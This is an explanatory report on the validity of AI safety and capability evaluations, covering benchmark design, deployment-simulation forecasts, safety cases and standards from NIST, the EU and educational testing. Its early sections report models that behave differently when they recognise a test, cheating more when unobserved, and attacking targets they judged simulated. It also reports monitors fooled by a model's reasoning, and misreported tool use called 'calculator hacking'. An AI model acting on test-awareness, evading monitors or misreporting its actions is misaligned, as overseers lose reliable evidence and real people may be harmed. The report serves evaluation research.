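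Recognizing a test could make a model behave better or worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that six models did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose moved its results in the opposite direction from telling it a false one. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small, tentative experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt mentioned a benchmark of agent behavior.

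Evaluators therefore cannot correct a safety score by adding or subtracting a standard amount. Even three million trials without misbehavior would help little if the model recognized them all as tests, because they would mainly show that it rarely misbehaves in tests.

### Tests designed to find failures

Many safety tests are unrepresentative on purpose, like the firm's experiment with missing order numbers. A stress test puts a model under unusual pressure or imitates a determined attacker. Any failure gives developers something to investigate, even if the circumstances would rarely occur in normal use.

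A failure isn't harmless just because the model believes the situation is artificial. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines a separate incident during an AISI test. In replicas of that test, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count such behavior as important evidence even when the model mentions a simulation.

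A stress test still doesn't measure how often a failure will occur in use. In Anthropic's replica of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models took harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, down from 80%. That looks like a real improvement, but Anthropic is unsure how worrying the remaining 30% is, partly because the newer models always said first, correctly, that the environment was simulated. A clean result also doesn't prove much about attackers or situations the testers didn't imitate.

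### Tests built from real use

Another response is to base tests on how people use models. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes one way to do this. OpenAI takes recent conversations with an older model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. It then measures how often these replies contain various kinds of misbehavior, such as lying about tool use. After release, it measures the same behaviors in real conversations and compares the rates.

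The replays look realistic to models. GPT-5.2 labeled 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and almost 100% of traditional tests such as SWE-bench.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, checked the forecasts using about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Among kinds of misbehavior whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", which had made earlier models misbehave, were right in seven. This is good evidence that replaying ordinary conversations can be more informative about common problems than collecting difficult ones.

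The forecasts of exact rates were less convincing. For GPT-5.4, the team fixed its predictions for 20 kinds of misbehavior before looking at the real rates, although it had updated its software after the model's release. Overall, the replays did no better than assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's. Where rates changed a lot, the replays beat that assumption in eight of 11 cases.

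The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a search. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers may be able to fix. Until they do, a low forecast is only weak evidence that a serious harm will be rare.

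The method still can't measure rare harms. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. On a service with a million messages a day, a harm just below that limit could occur about five times a day. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing at all in a million replays.

Old conversations also can't include requests that people will make only once a more capable model exists. The main study left out business accounts, conversations with attachments, and traffic from other companies' software, so its rates may not apply there. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't get such private data. They could use WildChat, a public collection of conversations, instead, but forecasts based on it were typically off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI data.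 Some outsiders may get a closer look at developers' tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week arrangement, agreed in November 2026, for Transluce staff to investigate how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture behavior such as deception.

Developers can also turn real incidents into tests. OpenAI did this after pausing internal use of a model that worked on long tasks, and reports that improvements on the new tests led to safer behavior in use. Most benchmarks lack such evidence that their results predict how a model will behave in use. But a failure has to happen, or nearly happen, before it can become a test, so this method is poorly suited to catastrophic failures.

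### Combining tests with other safeguards

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It can combine several kinds of tests with monitoring, limits on what the system can access, and plans for stopping it. This combination is sensible because safety benchmarks agree so little with one another. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a similar mix of fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and deliberate attempts to make models misbehave.

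Combining safeguards could greatly reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose a model takes a harmful action in at most one task in 10,000, and a monitor misses at most one harmful action in 100. If the two kinds of failure are independent, harm gets through in at most about one task in a million. Roughly 30,000 clean trials of the model and 300 of the monitor would support the two separate limits, whereas supporting the one-in-a-million limit by testing the model alone would take about three million.

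The saving depends on the model and the monitor failing independently, which testing them separately doesn't establish. Anthropic found that new monitors that read a model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. If a model gave equally persuasive reasoning for all its harmful actions, and the monitor missed half of them, harm would get through once in 20,000 tasks instead of once in a million. Other safeguards did better. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behavior, and the filters on its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. But monitoring may get harder. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in its pre-release tests, several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

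The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues for relying less on tests before release and more on gradual release, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorization. Gradual release limits how many people a failure can reach, and monitoring provides evidence about situations that nobody thought to test. Neither shows in advance that the first failure will be small enough to tolerate. A safety case also depends on facts about the model's surroundings. One written for Anthropic's cybersecurity tests would probably have included the assumption that the models could not reach the internet.

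## What a rigorous case for validity would contain

A safety case lays out an argument step by step, so that critics can see which assumption to attack. Specialists in educational testing write similar arguments about exam scores, using a method developed by Michael Kane. As Freiesleben and Zezulka describe it, the tester first states the conclusion they want to draw from a score and lists everything that must be true for it to follow. They then collect evidence for and against each assumption. If the evidence for an assumption is weak, they narrow the conclusion and check it again.

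### From answers to a decision

In Kane's account, a decision based on a performance rests on a chain of inferences, each of which needs its own evidence. For the firm's assistant, the chain has four steps.

| Step | What the firm infers | What it has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | A score from the assistant's answers | Right answers get marks and wrong ones don't |
| Generalization | Expected performance on all items of this kind | There are enough items, chosen fairly, and the results are stable |
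| Extrapolation | Performance with customers | The items match the firm's requests, need the skills the job needs, and come under similar conditions |
| Decision | Whether to launch | The performance is good enough, given what errors cost |

The firm's premise about accuracy and stability belongs to scoring and generalization, and its other three premises belong to extrapolation. None of the four premises covers the decision step.

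Hua and colleagues found serious gaps in scoring when they read the test code for all 25 public integration tasks in APEX-SWE, a coding benchmark. In 13 of the tasks, an agent could alter data it was supposed to preserve and still pass every test. One task involves uploading a file of user records. Its six tests check that the agent's script runs and puts a non-empty file in the right place, but none compares the records with the originals. When Hua and colleagues added that comparison, it caught three altered scripts that had passed all six tests.

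Conclusions drawn from low scores also need a supporting argument. In the Fragile Families Challenge, researchers tried to predict how young people's lives would turn out, and all the models did poorly. Some researchers wondered whether such outcomes are fundamentally unpredictable. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that concluding this requires ruling out other explanations, such as too little data or missing information.

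Kane's method also gives authors a clear way to report what they haven't yet established. *Framing, Judging, Steering* (2026), which proposes a way to assess how well students reason with AI, reports support for scoring and generalization but lists the later steps as open. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) does the same for a test of how well people use AI at work. For that test, only the scoring and the placing of the pass mark have support so far, all of it from simulations.

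### The rules for testing people

The best-known professional rules for such arguments are the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing. Three American organizations have published the Standards together since 1966, according to their *Open Access files*: the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), the American Psychological Association (APA) and the American Educational Research Association (AERA). The first formal guidelines date from 1954.

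Under the Standards, a test's developer has to state how people should interpret and use the scores, whom the test is for, and what construct it measures. Each intended use needs its own rationale and evidence. The evidence may concern the test's content, how test takers reach their answers, how the items relate to one another, how scores relate to other measures, or what happens when people use the test. No single kind is compulsory, and which kinds are relevant depends on the claim. If experts grade the answers, the developer should report how they were chosen and how well they agreed. A developer who claims that coaching hardly affects scores should document how much they change with coaching. Similarly, an AI company that advertises a benchmark score could usefully document how much the score changes with training on similar tasks.

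Developers and users share the work of validation. The developer has to warn people about likely uses that it hasn't validated, and anyone who wants to use the scores in a new way has to justify that use. One example in the Standards is a school district that tests whether children are ready for kindergarten and keeps out those with low scores. Even if the scores predict well how children cope with kindergarten tasks, the children with low scores might benefit most from attending, so the district has to evaluate its policy separately.

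The professional bodies have little power to enforce the Standards. The National Research Council's *Potential Strategies for Promoting Appropriate Test Use*, written in 1998, reports that compliance was voluntary for members of AERA and NCME, which had no procedures to monitor it. APA's harshest penalty appeared to be expulsion. Many of the teachers, school administrators and policymakers who used test results didn't know the Standards existed.

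The Standards are not law, but courts give them some force. Judges tend to be skeptical of experts who seriously contradict the Standards, according to an article on American test cases by Kraus (2022). In a long-running case about teacher certification in New York, courts found that the makers of one exam had not analyzed the job properly, had tried out the questions on an unrepresentative group, and had set a passing score unrelated to job performance. But courts are inconsistent. The National Research Council describes a 1977 case in which a court let South Carolina certify teachers by a fixed score on an exam, although the exam's developer had told the court that this use was improper.

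The rules are strictest for state school tests. The federal regulation *State responsibilities for assessment* (eCFR) requires these tests to be valid, reliable and fair for the purposes they serve, and consistent with nationally recognized testing standards. States must also publish evidence of the tests' technical quality and submit evidence for peer review.

The 2014 edition of the Standards is still current and is free to download from the official website. AERA has announced a committee to revise it (*Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards*, 2024). At a 2026 conference session, AERA and NCME were still inviting comments on major proposed changes.

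### Proposals for AI

Salaudeen and colleagues adapt this approach to AI, starting with the claim someone wants to make and asking what evidence it needs. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a summary for policymakers, reduces the method to three questions, the first being what exactly someone is claiming. *From Measurement to Meaning* (Koyejo, 2025) also describes a version that starts with the measurement. The firm would normally start with its claim. A benchmark maker who already has scores could start with them and work out which claims they support.

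A vague claim makes the first question hard to answer. *A shared standard for valid measurement of generative AI systems' capabilities* offers a template in which every evaluation measures the amount of some concept in a population of instances. The claim "good at customer service" specifies the concept but not the amount or the population of instances.

Bean and colleagues wrote their advice for people who build benchmarks. Their review of 445 benchmarks ends with eight recommendations:

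1. Define the phenomenon, including what the definition leaves out, and measure its parts separately.
2. Measure only that phenomenon, for example by checking whether models fail because of the answer format.
3. Choose items that represent the whole range of possible tasks, and check their quality.
4. If the items come from an older dataset, report its weaknesses and compare results on the old and new versions.
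5. Prepare for contamination by testing for it and keeping some items back.
6. Report the number of items and the uncertainty, and use statistical methods to compare models.
7. Analyze the errors to see whether they come from the phenomenon or from something else.
8. Justify the benchmark's construct validity, from the definition through to the final claim.

Bean and colleagues don't expect every benchmark to meet every recommendation. They suggest publishing the full checklist as an appendix, with a reason for each item skipped. This seems wise because a buyer can work around a known gap more easily than a hidden one.

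The list is strongest on scoring and generalization. Benchmark makers who follow it would explain why their test is relevant to real applications, but they would not have to measure results in use or set a threshold for a decision. The recommendations come from experts' reading of the 445 articles, and nobody has yet shown that benchmarks that follow this advice predict performance in use better than others.

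### A full argument for the firm's assistant

Suppose the firm wants to let its assistant settle requests without review. The numbers below are invented, including those carried over from earlier examples.

The firm claims that from January to June, the current version of the assistant, with its current settings, will correctly settle at least 88.2% of written requests from British customers. A request is correctly settled if the customer gets the outcome that company policy provides. The threshold is the break-even point from earlier, given that each right answer saves £4 and each wrong one costs £30. Before any testing, the firm also commits in writing to launch only if the whole 95% interval from a test with real customers is above 88.2%.

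This claim is about something staff can judge directly, case by case, so the firm doesn't need a theory of customer-service skill or evidence that its test measures that skill.

The firm's log for the past six months contains 60,000 written conversations with British customers. Staff sort them into the three types described earlier and draw a random sample of 500 from each. They can't know how a customer would have answered questions that nobody asked, so they give the assistant everything the customer eventually told the firm. This tests whether the assistant makes the right decision, but not whether it can get the facts from a confused customer.

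Two experienced employees grade each answer separately. They agree on 1,410 of the 1,500 answers, or 94%, and a third employee decides the rest. The firm also mixes in 60 answers that it knows are wrong, such as ones that grant refunds slightly above the permitted amount, and the graders catch 57. If they miss the same share of other errors, one in 20, a measured error rate of 6.0% means a true rate of about 6.3%.

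| Type of request | Share of requests | Correct out of 500 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: look up a fact | 20% | 485 | 97% ± 1.5 |
| B: apply a rule | 30% | 460 | 92% ± 2.4 |
| C: weigh conflicting accounts | 50% | 350 | 70% ± 4.0 |

When each type of request is weighted by its share of the total, overall accuracy is 82.0%, plus or minus 2.2 points, which is strong evidence against the claim. For types A and B alone, accuracy is 94.0%, plus or minus 1.5 points, so the firm narrows its claim to these two types and leaves type C to its staff.

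Choosing the best groups after seeing the results is risky, because some may have done well by luck. The firm limited this risk by defining the types beforehand, and the next step uses new data.

In the test with real customers, the assistant answers a random half of incoming type A and B requests for two weeks, about 1,150 in all. Staff approve each refund before the money goes out, but the firm counts the assistant's original decision. When a company wants to use operational data as evidence, Lin and colleagues recommend settling an "evaluation contract" in advance. This includes the outcome, the number of opportunities for it to occur, the conditions, how the data arise, and the comparison. The firm's contract also specifies that abandoned conversations stay in the sample.

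Reviewers grade 600 of these conversations, chosen at random, and find that the assistant settled 552 correctly, or 92.0% (plus or minus 2.2 points). This is a little lower than on the logged requests, partly because some customers left out facts and some simple questions turned into disputes.

**The decision.** The interval's lower end is 89.8%, or about 89.3% after allowing for errors that the graders miss. Both are above 88.2%, so the firm launches the assistant for types A and B. With 5,000 such requests a month and 92.0% accuracy, it can expect to gain about £6,400 a month.

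The weakest assumption is probably the cost of an error. If a wrong answer costs £45 on average instead of £30, the break-even point rises to 91.8%, and the same test results no longer justify a launch. The firm should therefore check what past errors have cost before paying for a larger sample.

The 600 conversations also provide little reassurance about rare harms. None of them disclosed another customer's address, but the true rate could still be 0.5%, or 25 disclosures a month. The firm therefore gives the assistant access only to the logged-in customer's records.

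The argument no longer holds if the developer updates the model, or if the firm changes the assistant's instructions, its tools or the refund policy. It also doesn't cover new kinds of request, such as questions about insurance. A change in the balance between types A and B would matter much less. If type B rose from 60% to 90% of the assistant's work, the results on logged requests imply that the score would fall by only 1.5 points.

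Some changes will escape notice, so staff grade 200 random conversations every month, and the firm stops and retests if 24 or more are wrong. If accuracy stays at 92%, the check will raise a false alarm in about 3% of months. If accuracy falls to 85%, the check will catch the drop in the first month about nine times out of ten.

### Smaller claims need less evidence

The firm needed all these steps because it wanted to forecast performance and act on the forecast. Other claims about the same assistant would need less evidence, and a few would need more.

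| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| It got 1,295 of these 1,500 logged requests right | Checked scoring |
| It beats a rival on requests like these | The same, plus a fair sample, the rival's answers to the same items, and an interval for the difference |
| It decides at least 80% of type B requests correctly when it has all the facts | Checked scoring, a random sample of type B, and an interval |
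| It will settle at least 88.2% of type A and B requests in use | The same for both types, plus a test with real customers |
| The firm should launch it | All of that, plus the costs of errors and safeguards against rare harms |
| It is good at customer service | A definition of the skill, and evidence from many firms and several kinds of test |

The 500 type B requests are enough to support the claim about type B without a live test. Accuracy on them was 92%, plus or minus 2.4 points, which is far above 80%. Even 100 requests would probably have been enough, since the margin at the same accuracy would have been about 5 points.

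A benchmark's name usually suggests the last claim, and the firm's study would provide very little evidence for it. But the firm doesn't need to know whether its assistant is good at customer service in general.

### Objections

If each grader takes four minutes per answer and earns £20 an hour, grading the logged and live conversations takes about 280 hours and costs £5,600. The study is worth the money, because launching the assistant for all requests at 82.0% accuracy would have lost £21,200 a month. But a shop with 300 requests a month would lose only about £640 a month from the same mistake, so it could reasonably skip the study and have someone check the answers. The Standards similarly accept that higher stakes may call for more evidence and that evidence from similar settings can help.

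The model may be replaced before the study ends, which is a serious problem for published research. The models in the medical trial described earlier were out of date by the time the trial was published. A company can run its own study faster because it can reuse most of the work when the model changes, including the claim, the sample, the grading rules and the threshold.

Suppose a new version gives the same outcome as the old one on 850 of the 1,000 type A and B requests. Staff then only have to grade the other 150, which takes 20 hours. The new version might question customers differently, so the firm still needs another live test, though possibly a shorter one. Even this may be too slow if the developer replaces models every few weeks and doesn't let the firm keep the old one. The firm would then have to rely mainly on its monthly checks and on limiting what the assistant can do.

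*Usage data are private.* Outsiders usually can't study the firm's log, and, as with Waymo's mileage records, the data often belong to a company with an interest in the result. The company can still publish its sampling method, the share of each type of request, the results for each type and the agreement between graders, without releasing any conversations. Readers could then reweight the results for their own mix of requests. They would still have to trust the company's account unless an independent evaluator could inspect the records. US school testing is a precedent, since the regulation requires states to publish evidence about the tests' quality and to submit to outside review.

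Kane's method applies to the claims that people actually make, so nobody has to validate every use of a general-purpose system. A developer could provide evidence for a few common uses and warn people about others, and a company with a special use could test that one itself. This division of work suits business customers fairly well, but it fails for someone who asks a chatbot about a headache. That person can't run a study, so the evidence has to come from the developer or from public research. For thousands of less common uses there will probably be no such evidence, and without it nobody knows how well the system performs.

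### What every published evaluation could include

A live test is too much to expect of everyone who publishes a benchmark score. Several other requirements are cheap:

- the exact claim, and likely uses that the evidence doesn't cover
- the model version, settings, tools and number of attempts
- where the items came from and how the makers chose them
- what the scoring checks and what it leaves unchecked
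- the number of items and an interval that allows for items that come in groups
- separate results for each main type of item
- what the makers did to look for contamination, even if the answer is nothing
- the results of a check on a random selection of items and their grading

Benchmark publishers already know most of what a rigorous case for validity would contain, or can calculate it from data they have. Hua and colleagues fit a large part of it on one page with four entries: the work that the benchmark represents, the conditions of the test, what the work has to produce, and which part of that output the score checks. A simple confidence interval takes minutes to calculate, so effort is a poor explanation for how rarely Bean and colleagues found uncertainty estimates.

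Checking the items takes the most work. Two people who each spend ten minutes on each of 100 random exam-style questions need about 33 hours in total. If they find no faults, the share of faulty items is probably below 3%. The same check could take weeks for long coding tasks, so makers of such benchmarks might check only 20 tasks and report how many they checked. A sample of that size would still reveal faults as common as those OpenAI found in SWE-Bench Pro.

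Stronger claims should come with more evidence. A company that advertises a benchmark score as a forecast of how its product will perform for customers should have compared the score with the product's actual performance for them, and should publish the comparison. If it hasn't made that comparison, it can still publish the score as a result on the benchmark.

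## Which evaluation standards exist and what they leave out

Nobody has to meet even the easiest requirements on that list before publishing a benchmark score. Governments have begun to recommend many of them, and the EU has written a few broader ones into law. People often call all of these recommendations and laws "standards", although some have much more authority than others.

A formal technical standard comes from a recognized standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members comment and vote on drafts. Companies follow it by choice unless a law or contract refers to it. Official guidance is advice from a government body and, unlike a legal duty, carries no penalty if ignored. A professional convention is what people in a field expect of one another, and it relies on reviewers, editors and reputation for enforcement. The AERA, APA and NCME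 Standards for testing people are a professional convention despite their name, although courts sometimes rely on them.

### NIST's draft on benchmarks

The main American document on benchmarks is NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, which NIST released as a draft on January 30, 2026. It is official but voluntary guidance, mainly for technical staff.

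The draft divides an evaluation into three stages. In the first, the evaluator decides what the evaluation is for and selects benchmarks that suit that purpose. In the second, the evaluator defines the protocol, runs the tests and looks for bugs. In the third, the evaluator analyzes the results statistically, shares the details of the evaluation, and makes only claims that the evidence supports.

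According to researchers at Princeton University, the draft sets four aims for the protocol: comparing models fairly, resembling actual use, controlling costs and getting good performance from the model. These aims can conflict, because a model may need more reasoning time to perform at its best than its users will pay for.

The advice on analysis also includes a warning that a margin of error may leave out the effects of prompt format and test environment. Some of the practices are still new, such as releasing transcripts (full records of what the model did in each test), which NIST classes as emerging. NIST also asked the public which other practices in the draft were established and which were emerging.

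The comment period ended on March 31. In July, the international network of AI institutes still cited the draft in its guidance, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. NIST AI 800-3, the report on mixed models described earlier, covers the statistics in more depth.

Another draft, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), is closer to the firm's problem. It introduces NIST AI 200-2, a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organization's own goals. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The organization combines several tests, as in a decathlon, and each test provides data on something the organization wants to know. Comments on this draft closed on October 6.

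The White House also completed a voluntary framework in August for testing the hacking capabilities of advanced models, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### What critics asked NIST to add

The Princeton researchers mainly object that AI 800-2 concentrates on capability and neglects reliability. They use "reliability" as engineers do, to mean how dependably a system works, whereas testing specialists use it to mean how consistently a test measures. NIST's own risk management framework makes "valid and reliable" the foundation of trustworthy AI. It defines reliability, following an ISO vocabulary, as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions.

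The researchers want evaluators to run each task several times, reword the instructions, simulate technical faults, ask the system how confident it is, and record how much harm its failures would do. They want to make repeated trials a basic requirement, whereas the draft discusses them mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

The case for repeated runs is strong for an assistant that issues refunds without review, because only repeated runs can show whether its failures are predictable. But they are a poor use of money for someone who only wants to estimate average accuracy on new items. If the budget covers 5,000 answers, using 5,000 different items once each would give a more precise estimate than using 1,000 items five times each, because new items also reduce the error from the choice of items. NIST could recommend repeated runs for claims about dependability without requiring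 them for every evaluation. The researchers suggest a similar distinction for reporting, noting that 90% accuracy may be enough when a person works with the system but inadequate when the system works alone.

Eighteen civil-society groups sent NIST a different criticism in the *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) from the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA). NFHA tried out the draft by testing whether language models show racial bias when they recommend houses to buyers. The most important decisions came in the first stage, when the evaluator chooses what to measure. A team could carry out every later step well and still miss discrimination because it never decided to look for it.

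The groups want evaluations in fields such as housing, lending and employment to cover two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means the system responds differently to identical requests from people of different groups. Disparate impact means one group has worse outcomes, even if the system applies the same rule to everyone. The groups also want separate results for each protected group, more benchmarks designed for these fields, and monitoring after launch.

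NFHA also found practical problems with automated scoring. People who checked the raw data discovered invented information and faulty prompt templates that the scoring had missed. The evaluation also relied on another company's model as a judge, so it would stop working if that company withdrew the model.

The point about the first stage is persuasive, since an overall score can't reveal a difference between groups that nobody measured. But the letter gives no figures from the housing test, so it doesn't show how large the problem was. The groups also ask NIST to "require" certain tests and make others mandatory, but voluntary guidance can only recommend them. A binding rule would have to come from legislation, a regulator or the terms on which agencies buy AI systems.

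### The international network's guidance

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its guidance in July 2026. Like AI 800-2, which it builds on, this is official guidance, but it addresses outside evaluators in particular. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes an earlier list of key practices and open questions that followed a December 2025 meeting in San Diego.

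The network recommends defining exactly what an evaluation measures, stating what the definition leaves out, and inspecting the items by hand where possible. Evaluators should keep full logs and record the model version, provider and settings. If a language model grades the answers, evaluators should compare its grades with human judgments on a representative sample. They should also report the uncertainty in the results and any sign that the tested model recognized the test.

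The network's advice on tuning is unusually specific. Evaluators often adjust prompts and settings to improve a model's performance, and if they do this on the items they use for the final score, the score will be too high. The network therefore suggests looking at two to five items first, tuning on 70% to 80% of the items, and keeping the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score.

If the firm tuned on about 750 of its 1,000 items and kept 250 for the score, the margin of error on 90.8% would double from about ±1.8 points to ±3.6. If it tuned on 200 and kept 800, the margin would be only ±2.0. The network says that its percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of items matters more, so the firm could choose the second split and still follow the advice.

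The document leaves out several subjects that matter for validity:

- how to build a new evaluation
- how to interpret the results
- evaluations of agents
- propensities, or behavioral tendencies
- human uplift studies, which measure how much AI improves people's ability to do a task
- tests of safeguards and attempts to break them
- expert assessment of specialized abilities
- open-world evaluations, an emerging field

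The first two omissions affect the firm most. Its best evidence came from a test it built from its own log, and its original mistake was to misinterpret a benchmark score. An evaluator could follow the recommended steps on the public customer-service benchmark and still conclude that the model will settle 91% of the firm's requests. The network's advice to consider whether the protocol resembles real use would make that mistake less likely. But the network doesn't explain how to forecast from a score, or when the evidence is too weak to do so.

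Omitting agents leaves a large gap because so many current products are agents. The network says many of its practices also apply to agents, and it refers readers to other work, including AI 800-2 and Rabanser and colleagues' study of agent reliability. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the members will now work on further best practices, particularly for agents. Omitting propensities matters most for safety claims.

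Members have also published posts on questions that the guidance leaves open. The French institute's post recommends that evaluators with limited time and money first work out which results would change the decision, then run light tests to see whether a deeper study is worthwhile. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), says evaluators should publish enough for readers to understand a result and use it responsibly. In AISI's summary of the Canadian position, evaluators should be as open as possible but withhold details that could help attackers or leak test items.

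### A draft on how much AI helps people

NIST has started work on one of the subjects the network left out. Its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) introduces the first public draft of NIST SP 2400-801, released on November 24, 2026. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term Executive Order 14434 tells US agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence", and NIST now calls its AI center CAISSI instead of CAISI. NIH's *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026) applies the new term to any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people. This is the existing legal definition of AI, so the guidance isn't limited to extremely powerful systems.

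An uplift study compares how well people do a task with the system and with whatever they would otherwise use, such as an internet search. The medical trial described earlier used this design and found negative uplift for naming relevant conditions. The same design can show whether a model helps a beginner do something dangerous.

Guidance on uplift would therefore help with the assumption that test performance carries over to actual use. SP 2400-801 is still a draft, and NIST is accepting comments until February 22, 2027.

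### Legal duties in the European Union

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Developers must train, validate and test such a system on data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, given the system's intended purpose. The data must also reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioral or functional setting in which people will use the system.

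The Act ties representativeness to a purpose, which avoids the vagueness that Kruskal and Mosteller complained about. A set of English-language job applications could be good test data for a system used in Ireland but poor test data for the same system in Poland. But the Act doesn't specify how close a match is "sufficient", or how a developer should demonstrate it.

The duty is also limited to developers of high-risk systems and doesn't cover people who publish benchmarks. If the firm sold to customers in the EU, its assistant would probably not count as high-risk as long as it only answered questions and handled returns. If the firm also used the assistant to decide which customers were creditworthy, Article 10 would apply.

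Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state its accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The Act leaves the details of measurement to later work and requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them with standardized protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

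The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that Appendix 3 of the Code of Practice's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A result has internal validity if it reflects what happened in the test rather than a flaw in the method, such as leaked answers or broken grading code. It is reproducible if someone else can repeat the evaluation and get the same result.

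These requirements apply fully only to companies that have signed the Code, which is voluntary. Companies that haven't signed must show in another way that they meet the legal duty. Signatories' safety tests must have external validity, meaning that they are a reasonable guide to what the model does outside the test. This is a demanding condition. METR needed four maintainers and 296 code reviews to check it for a single coding benchmark. There is no agreed amount of evidence, so one developer could run a study like METR's while another writes a paragraph explaining why its tests are realistic.

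### Formal standards that are late or too general

EU lawmakers expected formal standards to fill in the details. A company that follows a "harmonized" standard, meaning one the EU has officially recognized, is presumed to meet the legal requirements that standard covers. In 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write such standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and at the end of 2025 the standards on data quality and accuracy were still drafts.

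As adopted in 2024, the Act applied the high-risk rules from August 2, 2026 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2027 to AI in products that already need safety approval. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively, largely because the standards weren't ready. Companies with high-risk systems can't rely on either set of dates without checking the current text of the Act.

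ISO develops its AI standards jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The best known is ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), which covers how an organization manages AI. A company can get a certificate for its management system without showing that any benchmark it uses is valid. ISO/IEC TS 4213 (2022) describes how to measure the performance of systems that sort inputs into classes, such as the handwritten digits in MNIST. ISO/IEC 5259-2 (2024) includes representativeness among its measures of data quality. ISO and IEC are also developing a series on testing AI, ISO/IEC 42119.

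None of these published standards settles how to show that a language-model benchmark measures reasoning, or that its scores predict performance in use. This is difficult partly because general-purpose models have so many uses. Researchers at Princeton University point to aviation, where a system has to meet a reliability target before it enters service, and the target depends on how serious a failure would be. Aviation regulators can set such targets because they know what each part of an aircraft is for. A similar standard could work for AI systems that approve refunds, but writing one for a chatbot that people use for almost anything would be much harder.

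### NIST's tests on hidden data

NIST is also trying to improve benchmarks by running its own. In the road map for its AI Technology Evaluation program (AITE), NIST (2026) describes how it will test models on data that their developers can't see. Data providers will supply an unpublished dataset and a task, and model providers will submit models. NIST will run the tests and publish the scores with measures of uncertainty.

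This deals directly with contamination, but the program is still very small. It started in July 2026 with three tests and results from one model. NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tests over four phases but has not given dates for the phases.

AITE does much less for representativeness. The first three tests involve quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomic data and events in videos. In the early phases, NIST will choose new datasets partly by how easy they are to add. This is sensible for a new program, but it is a form of convenience sampling, so an average over the tests won't describe any particular use. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page says not to expect similar results on new data and tasks. NIST thinks some generalization might become possible with many more datasets.

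If a data provider submitted a random sample of its own requests to the program and NIST accepted it, the provider would learn how several leading models perform on its cases, without giving the models' developers a chance to train on them.

### Publishing the results behind the average

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish the result for every item, in a common format, alongside the average score. Each record would contain the item, the test conditions, the model's response and its score. Evaluators already produce this information when they run a benchmark, but usually discard it or keep it private.

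With item-level results, readers could do much of the analysis that earlier sections described. The firm could reweight the items to match its own requests, compare two assistants item by item, or leave out tasks that an audit had found broken.

OpenEval, a public collection of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to more than 160,000 items, was built to show that the idea is practical. Some datasets have results from 252 models and others from only 11. OpenEval's format stores the original item separately from the version the model received, so users can check whether a change in wording could explain why two evaluators got different scores.

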